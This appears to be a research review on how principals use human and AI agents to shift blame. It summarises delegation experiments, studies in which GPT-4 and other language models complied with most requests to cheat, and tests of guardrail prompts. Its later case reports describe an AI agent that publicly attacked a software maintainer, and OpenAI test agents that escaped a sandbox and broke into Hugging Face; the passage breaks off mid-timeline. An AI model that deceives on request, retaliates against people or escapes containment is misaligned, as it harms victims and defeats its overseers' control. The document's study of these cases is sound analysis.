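The recipients in Hamman and colleagues' experiments could not retaliate, so the experiments could not show whether hiring an agent protects a principal from retaliation. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let the victims punish and measured whom they punished.

The participants were students in Zurich, excluding those who studied economics or psychology. Each group of four had 20 points to divide. One player, the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to two recipients. He could also let the second player choose. One recipient, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40.

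Recipients stated how they would punish in every possible situation before they knew what had happened. The main version had 144 participants. In a variant, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. In another, he could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split himself. In a third, people played ten rounds in changing groups.

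| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The second player, when the dictator could not choose it himself | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The second player, over ten rounds | 0.86 | 3.09 |

Delegation cut the dictator's punishment for the same unfair outcome by 69 per cent. The reduction was smaller in the variant with a die, where dictators lost 4.64 points when they chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98 when a die roll produced it.

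Because the recipients could punish, the experiment comes very close to the payoff model of loose control. A dictator who was fair ended with 4.80 points on average, and one who was openly unfair ended with 4.73. Among the second players who received the choice, 40 per cent were unfair, so a dictator who delegated could expect:

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93

Here 0.24 is the small punishment that dictators received even when the second player was fair. The dictator's whole advantage came from lighter punishment. If recipients had punished an unfair choice made after delegation as heavily as a direct one, the result would have been 4.75, slightly worse than being fair.

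Dictators responded to this incentive, with 17 per cent delegating when nobody could punish and 56 per cent when recipients could. The share rose from 53 per cent in the first five of the ten rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and recipients showed no sign of becoming harsher towards dictators who delegated. But the groups changed every round, so recipients could not build a case against a particular dictator, as a regulator might against an insurer with several incidents.

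Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments by how much each player raised the chance of an unfair outcome. Let p be that chance before anyone has acted, and β the chance that a second player will be unfair if given the decision. Delegating moves the chance from p to β, and the second player's unfair choice moves it from β to 1. If β is higher than p, the dictator's share of responsibility is:

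(β − p) / (1 − p)

With the frequencies in the experiment, p was 0.39 and β was 0.40, so the formula puts the dictator's share of the blame at about 2 per cent. He actually received a quarter of the two players' combined punishment. That would fit the formula if recipients expected about 64 per cent of second players to be unfair. They may also have blamed the dictator simply for passing up the chance to be fair. The formula fits the die version less well. Since it assumes that chance can't be responsible, a dictator who raises the risk by delegating to a die should bear all the blame, but recipients blamed him less than that. Across the versions, the formula still predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

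If everyone knew that the second player would be unfair, β would be 1 and the dictator would be fully responsible. By this reasoning, delegating protects a principal most when the agent might well have acted fairly.

Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, found the same pattern of punishment among American students online. They then let recipients give rewards instead. Dictators received smaller rewards when the second player made the fair choice than when the dictators made it themselves. Delegation therefore reduces the credit a principal gets when things go well, which complicates the old advice to politicians to keep the credit and pass on the blame.

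Some firms have advertised this service. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to troubled companies and pointed out that these executives could make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent leaders who followed would not be resented for them.

### Intermediaries with little or no power

Blaming the second player in the Zurich experiment made some sense, because he could have chosen fairly. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested whether using an intermediary still reduces the dictator's punishment when the intermediary has nothing to decide.

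Sixty-four participants played in groups of four and took each role once. The dictator could divide $10 with a recipient herself or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, who had $5 of his own and could not refuse. The intermediary then divided the $10 but had to keep at least the price he had paid, so if the price was $10, the recipient got nothing. A fourth player saw all this and could reduce the dictator's earnings.

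When the dictator kept $10 directly, the observer took away $5.22 on average. When she sold the right to an intermediary for $10, the observer took $4.30, leaving her 92 cents better off. In both cases she had arranged for the recipient to get nothing, and the intermediary made no profit.

Selling the right reduced punishment only when the dictator was very greedy. When the dictator gained $7, the average punishment was almost the same whether he took the money directly ($2.03) or sold the right for $7 to an intermediary who took nothing more for himself ($2.02). Most observers were not fooled much either. Much of the effect came from 28 of the 64, who punished direct action more harshly than selling more often than they did the reverse. Participants who sold the right when they were dictators were more lenient towards others who did so.

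Coffman concludes that people judge an act by its direct consequences rather than its overall fairness. Even a completely passive intermediary puts distance between the dictator and the recipient. Adding a bystander was not enough to reduce punishment by a statistically reliable amount in a version where the dictator could allow a third party to take money.

Coffman's 18 per cent discount is much smaller than the 69 per cent in Zurich. One likely reason is that Coffman's observer could punish only the dictator, whereas the recipients in Zurich had someone else to punish. Another is that the second player in Zurich had a real choice.

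A follow-up to the Zurich experiment separated these two explanations by keeping the second target and removing the fair option, so that an intermediary who was delegated the choice could pick only between two unfair splits. Recipients still punished dictators less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split themselves, and the dictators who delegated earned more. Recipients also punished the intermediary more when he made the choice than when the dictator chose an unfair split herself, though he could not make the outcome fair. They did not punish him more when he could only start a random draw between the two splits.

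So a principal can apparently shift some blame by giving an intermediary a choice that makes no difference. A junior employee who approves four hundred of an agent's emails an hour is in much the same position. The recipients in the experiment knew that neither option was fair, whereas a customer who learns that "a member of staff approved the message" would not know how little that approval meant.

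Visible attempts to shift blame can backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott (2018) had either the dictator or a spokesperson tell recipients about an unfair decision. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson delivered the news. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while dictators tended to explain why the decision was necessary. Garofalo and Rott suggest that recipients saw the regret as an attempt to escape blame. The experiment does not contradict the Zurich result, because the spokesperson only announced the decision, whereas the second player in Zurich made it. But it suggests that a principal's choice of intermediary matters less if the apology makes people wonder why the intermediary is involved.

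### Looking better to others and to oneself

People may want an excuse to give others, like the insurance director who deletes emails, or to give themselves, like the colleague who stops reading complaints.

In the experiment where a computer could cut dictators off, a dictator who let time run out could hide from the recipient, but she could also tell herself that the computer had chosen. The experiment therefore does not separate these motives. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a design by Andreoni and Bernheim that separates them better. Chance sometimes imposed an outcome that was bad for the recipient, who could not tell whether chance had intervened, though the dictator knew what she had chosen. Dictators tended to pick the same bad outcome that chance might have imposed. They could not have been deceiving themselves this way, so they must have cared what other people thought.

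The double-blind experiment by Larson and Capra isolates the other motive, self-image. Nobody could connect a participant with a choice, so participants had little reputation to protect, but they still avoided the information. Grossman and van der Weele offer a model of why, in which people care about money and about what they can infer about themselves from their own behaviour. Suppose that half of those who don't click would have been fair if they had known the facts. A dictator who doesn't click can then still believe there is an even chance that she is a fair person. She can't believe this if she clicks, sees that the recipient will lose and takes the $6 anyway. Her ignorance protects her self-image even though she chose it, as long as enough fair people also don't click.

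Adding punishment in the Zurich experiment raised delegation from 17 to 56 per cent, and this increase measures the wish to avoid other people's reactions. The 17 per cent who delegated without that threat may have wanted to feel less responsible, but a few may have had other reasons. In Hamman and colleagues' experiments, recipients could not punish and still got very little, which suggests that the principals delegated for their own comfort.

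This distinction affects what would change a principal's behaviour. The British Psychological Society describes two studies in which people first said how altruistic they were and were then asked whether they wanted more information. About 80 per cent said yes, because ignorance no longer helped them keep a flattering view of themselves. A similar question might influence the colleague who ignores complaints, but it would not affect the director, who already knows what she is and is worried about the regulator.

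### Small stakes, students and anonymity

Limited evidence suggests that wilful ignorance doesn't fade as the stakes rise. *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2013) found that ignorance and selfish behaviour rose when fairness cost the decider more, while the size of the benefit to the other person had little effect. Some people in other experiments stayed ignorant even when it cost them money. Experiments with $1 at stake may still be a poor guide to a company that stands to gain millions, because people may skip a fact worth a dollar as hardly worth the click but look carefully when something serious is at stake. If van der Weele's result carries over to larger sums, though, such a company may be more likely to stay ignorant, even when customers with flooded houses have much to lose.

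The amounts in all these studies were still small. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, expected hypothetical choices to be more spread out than choices about real money, but found the opposite with 1,195 participants. Because the effect of even a few pounds was hard to predict, researchers should be careful about applying these results to decisions involving several million.

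The participants were usually students, but the ignorance result has also appeared among workers on online platforms and in several countries. The delegation results come from a narrower range of participants. Argenton and colleagues recruited students so that their sample would resemble the one in Zurich. None of these experiments tested directors or officials, who have practice at delegating and lawyers to advise them. They might use an intermediary more skilfully than students, or have more to lose from being seen to use one.

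Anonymity is harder to assess because it has opposing effects. A named executive has a reputation to protect, so an excuse is more useful to her than to an anonymous student. But people can ask her why she didn't know, and a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Grossman and Hua report that third parties who can inform or punish sometimes reduce ignorance, but not always. They also cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance still protected people from some blame.

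The larger difference from strategic disavowal is that the punishers in Zurich and in Coffman's experiment knew that the dictator had delegated, what the intermediary could do and what he chose. Nobody destroyed a record or denied an order. In the payoff model, these experiments therefore show that people impose a lighter sanction, S, for an act they can fully attribute. They do not measure a lower chance of attribution, a2. The American cadets were similarly less willing to strike Iran when it acted through a group they believed it sponsored.

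## Experiments on delegating to machines and on who gets blamed

In the Zurich experiment, dictators who let another player make the unfair choice lost far fewer points than those who made it themselves. An AI agent might be even more useful than a person to a principal who wants to avoid blame, because it needs only a goal to start work and is less likely to refuse. But it might also be less useful, because nobody can take points from a machine, so angry victims may look for the person behind it.

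Some experiments measure what people ask machines to do, and others measure whom observers blame afterwards. Hardly any do both.

### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave Americans a small financial incentive to lie and several ways to have a machine lie for them. Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Cheating in this game predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling, even though the sums are tiny.

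In the first experiment, 152 people reported their own rolls and 445 had to let a simple program do it. The researchers gave each of the 445 one of three ways to instruct the program:

- With explicit rules, participants stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports. One set was honest, one inflated some rolls, and one reported a six every time.
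- With a high-level goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In a second experiment, with 801 people, delegation was voluntary. The share of honest participants was almost the same in both experiments. The table gives its approximate value and the 95 per cent confidence interval for each experiment.

| Method of reporting | Honest share | Interval, compulsory delegation | Interval, voluntary delegation |
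|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting one's own rolls | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| High-level goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The way the researchers counted honest participants may explain part of the steep fall. Participants with the dial counted as honest only if they chose "maximize accuracy", the first of seven positions. Someone who turned the dial at random would have landed there 14 per cent of the time, close to the observed 15 per cent. But random turning can't explain why so many people chose full profit. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, puts full cheating under this method at between a third and a half. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of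 sorting people into categories. Vague goals therefore did increase cheating, but the 15 per cent figure may understate how many people wanted to be honest.

When delegation was voluntary, about half of the participants delegated, whichever method of instructing the program they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when they could give the program training data or a goal, since these methods let them cheat without spelling it out. People who chose to delegate were about as honest as people who had to, so the option did not mainly attract would-be cheats.

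### What the vague goal shows about motive

An insurance director who gives her AI agent only a sales target does something like setting the dial to profit. In these experiments, people who would rarely have misreported a die roll themselves obtained false reports when they only had to name a goal. A firm that chooses how its managers instruct their software could therefore get misconduct from managers who would never commit it themselves.

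The researchers expected this result because they thought vague methods offered more plausible deniability. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, compares setting the profit goal to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Honesty had already fallen from 95 to 75 per cent under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. A participant who tells a program to report a six whenever the die shows a one has stated the lie in full, so vagueness can't account for that part of the fall. People may find it easier to cheat once, in advance, than to look at ten rolls and lie about each.

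The participants also had nobody to deny anything to, because the game had no victim who could punish them and the researchers could see both the rolls and the dial. Any comfort they took from the vague goal was probably private, as it is for players in dictator games who avoid learning what the recipient will get, whereas strategic disavowal concerns what other people can prove.

A more ordinary explanation is that some participants may have taken a dial marked "maximize profit" as the researchers' permission to take the money. Köbis and colleagues got the same result after relabelling the ends of the dial so that it ran from not prioritising profit at all to fully prioritising it. But the new labels still offered profit as an option, so they don't rule this explanation out.

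The researchers measured guilt, a sense of responsibility and fear of punishment after each experiment, which might have helped to separate these explanations, but they found no clear pattern.

### Putting the request into words

People usually instruct current AI agents in ordinary language, which lets them be as blunt or vague as they like. In a third experiment, 390 principals wrote instructions for reporting the die rolls, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents and earned more if they did as the principal wanted.

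Principals said that about 25 per cent of their instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as under explicit rules. This fits poorly with the idea that vagueness alone makes people dishonest. Principals could have written only "make as much as you can", but most asked for honest reports.

Some participants may have been hinting that the agent should cheat, however. Independent readers thought that 25 per cent of the instructions asked for a little cheating, whereas the writers admitted to this in only 10 per cent. Scientific American quotes two participants. One told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The other wrote more bluntly, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Only the first could later claim to have asked for honesty, much as officials who spoke of "disposing of" Castro could claim to have meant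 something else.

The principals did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more than they asked a person to, but a fourth experiment found a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, which were subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their earnings and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent.

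Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded to requests to cheat as much as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people complied with 42 per cent of these requests in the die game, and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent. In the tax game, people complied with 26 per cent and GPT-4 with 61 per cent. The agents did not know whether the principal had written the instruction for a person or a machine, so the wording doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied with most of the requests.

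But a principal who wants deniability avoids blunt requests, and with milder ones the gap nearly disappeared. When principals in the tax game asked for only some cheating, 43 per cent of human agents under-reported the income, and GPT-4 did so 38 per cent of the time. In the die game, GPT-4 was slightly more dishonest than people given similar requests. The experiments therefore show that these models would carry out an order that many people would refuse, but they give little reason to think that the models were more likely than people to act on a hint.

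Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings could stop the models from cheating. They used a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. Each message appeared either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the principal's instruction.

In the die game, all six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still cheated in most cases under five of them. Only the sixth, a flat prohibition at the end of the principal's instruction, changed their usual response. That prohibition also worked best in the tax game, where the specific reminder in the background instructions had no reliable effect. Whoever writes such a prohibition has to foresee the misconduct and name it. A principal who keeps control loose on purpose does not want to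 do either, so the prohibition would have to come from someone else.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current models may respond quite differently. The findings about what people request will probably remain accurate for longer than these compliance rates.

Principals can also get dishonest results without giving any instructions. In a supplementary experiment, principals chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiments similarly hired selfish agents. A sales director who compares AI agents only by revenue could end up with the most deceptive one without asking for deception or even noticing it.

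However, 74 per cent of participants in both the die and tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Even if the machine gave them cover for cheating, most did not value that cover enough to want to delegate again. But the task was short and easy, and few firms would give up an AI agent's labour as readily as these participants gave up the machine's help.

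### Handing over responsibility

Other researchers have looked more directly at whether people use machines to feel less responsible. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, offered participants a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could also delegate the decision. In a first experiment with 800 people, 7 per cent delegated when the delegate was another participant and 17 per cent when it was an AI. In larger German and American samples, the shares were 18 and 28 per cent.

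In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to a person said they did so to hand over responsibility, compared with 19 per cent of those who delegated to the AI. Because more people chose the AI, the numbers were similar, at about 12 and 13 people. Most of the AI's lead came from people who said it would make a better decision. About 30 gave that reason for choosing the AI, and one gave it for choosing a person.

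But people may have believed in the AI's judgement partly because the belief was convenient. Hüholt and Szech told some participants in the larger experiment that their choice might lead to a real donation and others that it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating of its ability was 2.81 out of 5 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the AI's average rating was 2.47 in both cases. Participants who could delegate a real choice to the AI had learned no more about it than the others, but they had a stronger reason to think well of it.

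The effect is small, but it suggests how a principal could sincerely deny wrongdoing. A director who has persuaded herself to trust the agent can later truthfully tell a regulator that she trusted it. But neither donation was wrong or benefited the participants, so the experiments show people avoiding a hard choice, which is different from escaping blame for a bad one.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), Tontrup and Sprigman studied a choice in which people could gain money by being selfish. Participants divided $10 with a recipient and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although using it made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent used it, and they gave away significantly less money. For comparison, other participants had an ordinary computer program that did the same job without appearing to act for itself.

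People with more generous dispositions were more likely to use the AI option, which fits the idea that they had more guilt to avoid, rather than the idea that the option simply appealed to selfish people. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Of these studies, this result comes closest to showing that people use a machine to shift blame onto it, although the participants may have adjusted their belief to suit their choice, as in the donation experiment. The result also concerns their own view of who was responsible, not what they expected others to think.

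*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) found no special advantage in having a machine as a partner. The experiment was run in 2016 with 399 people, mostly students in Germany. Two dictators each chose between an equal and an unequal split, and the unequal split took effect only if both chose it. In some groups, a computer made one of the two choices.

On a scale from 0 to 100, dictators who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than dictators who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer felt about 16 points less responsible. The difference between human and computer partners was well within the range of chance, and guilt and selfish choices did not differ significantly between the two groups either.

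This may have little bearing on current AI agents. The computer chose each option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and Kirchkamp and Strobel told participants so. They deliberately left out the unpredictability of a complex machine, which a principal would cite when disowning an AI agent.

### Whether observers excuse the principal

A principal who feels less responsible may still face angry customers. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested how people treat someone whose machine has failed them. In 2019 they had 149 participants at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether their own answers or an agent's answers would determine another person's payment. The agent was another participant for some, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to perform equally well.

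The people affected could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for every possible case before learning what had happened. The table shows the average changes.

| What happened | Human agent available | Machine agent available |
|---|---|---|
| The decider's own answer was right | +€2.03 | +€2.38 |
| The decider delegated and the agent was right | +€2.09 | +€2.70 |
| The decider's own answer was wrong | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
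| The decider delegated and the agent was wrong | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the machine received about 44 cents more than people who had failed on their own, a statistically significant difference. Those who had relied on another person received only 10 cents more, which could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people could shift blame to a machine but not to another human. Participants on average rewarded even failure, so people who relied on the machine received a larger bonus rather than a smaller fine.

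The evidence that machines are better scapegoats than people is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Delegating to a machine helped by about 35 cents more than delegating to a person. Judging from the p-values reported for each group, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the kind of agent made no difference. With about 75 people in each group, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

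Deciders did not take advantage of the leniency. When a machine was available, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent when a person was, a difference that was not significant either. People delegated more if they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which suggests that they were trying to help the person whose payment was at stake. They also gained nothing from a wrong answer and had no chance to learn how others would react to one. In the Zurich experiment, where people could profit from unfairness and played ten rounds, delegation became more common with practice, which a company that has handled many complaints about its software has also had.

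Gogoll and Uhl, two of the same researchers, had earlier found nearly the opposite. In their experiment, as Kirchkamp and Strobel describe it, people could hand a decision affecting someone else to either a person or a computer, and only 27 per cent chose the computer. Impartial observers gave larger rewards for delegating to a person, whatever the outcome. The results may conflict because those who chose the computer had passed over a person, which may have looked careless, whereas no one in the later experiment had both options. The published version of the later paper, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), describes the wider evidence as ambiguous, though it cites research in which observers found less fault with people who monitored an AI than with people who worked without one.

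### Blame when the user gives only a goal

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied the instruction, which none of the experiments on observers described so far had done. They used a story about an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts, and asked British and American participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI were each to blame.

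| The user's part in the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI only to make money | 50 | 74 |
| Had no part in the goal, which the AI chose itself | 49 | 73 |

Users received more than 40 per cent less blame when they did not tell the AI which method to use. Users who gave the AI the goal of making money received no more blame than those whose AI chose that goal itself.

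Blame also depended on how the system was described. In another version of the story, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. Blame on the user who had asked only for money fell to 28, although the user had done the same thing, while blame on a user who had ordered the hacking did not fall. A firm whose agent combines one company's model with another company's software might therefore escape some blame just by explaining how the system works.

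These ratings can be used in the payoff model to test whether lighter blame alone would make loose control worthwhile. Suppose that investigators trace the insurance director's part with a probability of 0.9 whether she orders the lies or gives only a goal, and that sanctions are proportional to blame. If ordering the lies brings a sanction of 50, giving only a goal would bring one of about 29. Loose control would then lose her 1.1, so she would do better to prevent the lies. If the system were described as two parts, the sanction would fall to about 15 and loose control would earn her 0.4. Courts don't set fines by public opinion, but the calculation suggests that a principal usually needs some doubt about her part, as well as some sympathy, to gain from loose control.

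The sympathy may also be deserved. The user in the story asked for money, and nothing suggested that they expected a crime, so a careful observer ought to blame them less than someone who ordered the hacking. The most relevant story for strategic disavowal would involve a user who knows that the AI tends to break the law when told to make money, and who therefore gives it only that instruction. Carro and Lagnado did not include such a user, so their results can't show whether people would see through the tactic.

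They did test something similar for the company that built the AI. In one story, the developer found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both, so skipping the tests did not protect it. The stories also differed in what the user had asked for, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. Adding a careless developer lowered the ratings for a user who had given only a goal but hardly changed those for the AI. A principal may gain more by blaming another company than by blaming the AI.

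### When the machine gives no cover

Several recent experiments found that people who use AI are blamed as much as those who don't, or more. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when something went morally wrong, observers held a person more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if it was another person. The paper attributes this to observers seeing the human as the more autonomous member of a human-AI team. This resembles a moral crumple zone, and a junior employee who approves an agent's emails could end up in one.

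Selfishness may also look worse when it comes from a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how socially appropriate various offers were in a dictator game. They considered unfair offers less appropriate when a machine made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. The paper concludes that people can't simply push the blame onto machines. However, the ratings concern only the offers, and someone could find an offer inappropriate and still be unsure whether to blame the user, the developer or the software.

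Advice from an AI seems to be no better an excuse than advice from a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), how much observers punished selfish behaviour depended on what the advice said, not on whether it came from an AI or a person. Someone who receives advice still makes the decision, so advice is a weaker excuse than delegating the decision to an agent.

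Much of the disagreement makes sense if people blame an agent more when it seems more autonomous. In the bank story, participants mostly blamed the user when the AI carried out an order and the AI when it chose the method. Carro and Lagnado contrast the first result with earlier research in which one person ordered an act and another carried it out. Observers in that research generally treated the person who carried out the act as its main cause. An explicit order may therefore be harder to disown when an AI agent carries it out than when a person does. For the same reason, a principal who has given only a goal benefits from presenting the agent as independent.

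Autonomy doesn't fully explain how people assign blame. Carro and Lagnado also review research from other settings, in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers but blamed humans and AI about equally in health care.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about a fertiliser that could pollute the groundwater. Its user, Jarvis, was described as an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. If the robot had known about the risk, they even blamed it less when it caused harm than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

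Stuart and Kneer suspect that real victims make people look harder for a human who is responsible. If so, people may have shifted blame from the robot to the farming company that used it. But they asked only about Jarvis, so their results don't show whether the company was better or worse off for using a robot. Many studies of blame for machines likewise don't measure how much people blame whoever used the machine, which is what matters most to a principal deciding how to control an agent.

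### The untested link

People asked for more cheating when they only had to set a goal, and observers blamed a user less for giving only a goal. None of these experiments tested whether people give vague instructions because they expect less blame. Köbis and colleagues decided which participants got the dial, and nobody could punish participants for how they set it. Participants in the bank-story experiment judged a user's instruction but did not write one. The deciders in Feier and colleagues' experiment could face a penalty, but they could not choose between clear and vague instructions and seem not to have foreseen the leniency they would receive.

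People who delegate to an AI may also expect observers to blame them less than observers actually do. Hüholt and Szech cite research by Dong and Bocian in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. Principals may therefore give vague instructions in the hope of an excuse that nobody else accepts, or give them for convenience and discover the excuse later.

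To tell these apart, researchers would have to let people choose between explicit rules and a goal, ask how much blame they expect for each, and vary whether victims can see the instruction before deciding on a punishment. If people choose based on the blame they expect, they should choose vague goals much less often when victims can see who chose the goal and what the alternative was. In *Delegated Misalignment*, a warning that researchers would trace every action sharply reduced harmful delegation by one language model, but it is still unknown whether such a warning would lead people to choose clearer instructions.

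## Cases in which deployed AI systems were blamed or disowned

Four cases from 2022 to 2026 give some evidence of how principals behave when their own system harms someone. Experiments can show how people assign blame in a story about a machine, but not this. Nothing published about the four cases shows that a principal kept control loose in order to have an excuse, so it would be wrong to call any of them strategic disavowal. The principals also denied quite different things.

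| Case | What the principal denied | What the principal accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Being liable for what the chatbot told a customer | That the chatbot's words were misleading |
| The agent that attacked a software maintainer | Ordering the attack or reading it before publication | Setting up the agent and mostly leaving it alone |
| OpenAI's agents | That anyone directed the intrusions | That its agents carried them out and its safeguards fell short |
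| Hacking with Anthropic's Claude | Any involvement by China | Nothing |

### The airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

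Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

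The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of Air Canada's argument, not the airline's own wording. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following a link in the chatbot's answer. Rivers replied that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another.

Air Canada stood to gain about C$650, the difference between the fares. It could have foreseen that its chatbot would get some questions about fares wrong, and it could easily have checked the answers against its own policy page. But these facts are equally consistent with carelessness. An employee had also admitted to Moffatt, long before the hearing, that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

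Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires only a lack of reasonable care, so he did not need to decide what the airline had wanted. The airline tried to disown the chatbot after the harm, but this failed easily because the chatbot was on its own website and Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. In the payoff model, a2 was close to 1, so loose control would have given the airline no protection even if it had wanted any.

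### The agent with an anonymous operator

Attribution was much harder in the second case. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human to take part in each contribution and had set this task aside for newcomers. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own status. It later posted an apology.

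Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and asked whoever ran the agent to come forward. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, so he could not simply ask a company to name its customer.

The operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator gave it little guidance, often only a few words at a time, and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but also, in cruder words, not to be unpleasant.

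Shambaugh's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward* (2026), adds that the operator had switched between models from several suppliers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This is the detail in the case that looks most like an attempt to avoid scrutiny, but it also fits someone who valued privacy or was trying out different models.

The timing of the agent's activity partly supports the operator's account. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came about eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was doing most of the posting. But the operator could still have sent one short message suggesting a reply to Shambaugh. Only the operator's logs could rule that out, and an anonymous operator could edit them before publishing them.

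An agent told not to back down was likely to quarrel with somebody, though a researched personal attack was harder to predict. The operator seems to have gained nothing from it except an interesting result. An anonymous operator also has little use for strategic disavowal, because anonymity makes a1 as low as a2. Ordering the attack would have been just as safe as leaving it to the agent. If the operator told the truth, he or she was a hobbyist who acted carelessly or recklessly.

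### How OpenAI's agents got out

The OpenAI incidents were much larger, and investigators have far more records of them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents for hacking ability when they escaped from a closed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a message board that the agents had improvised, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the intrusion.

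Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report the company published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 18 June | An agent breaks into an Australian government portal |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, but those on call advise that it need not stop |
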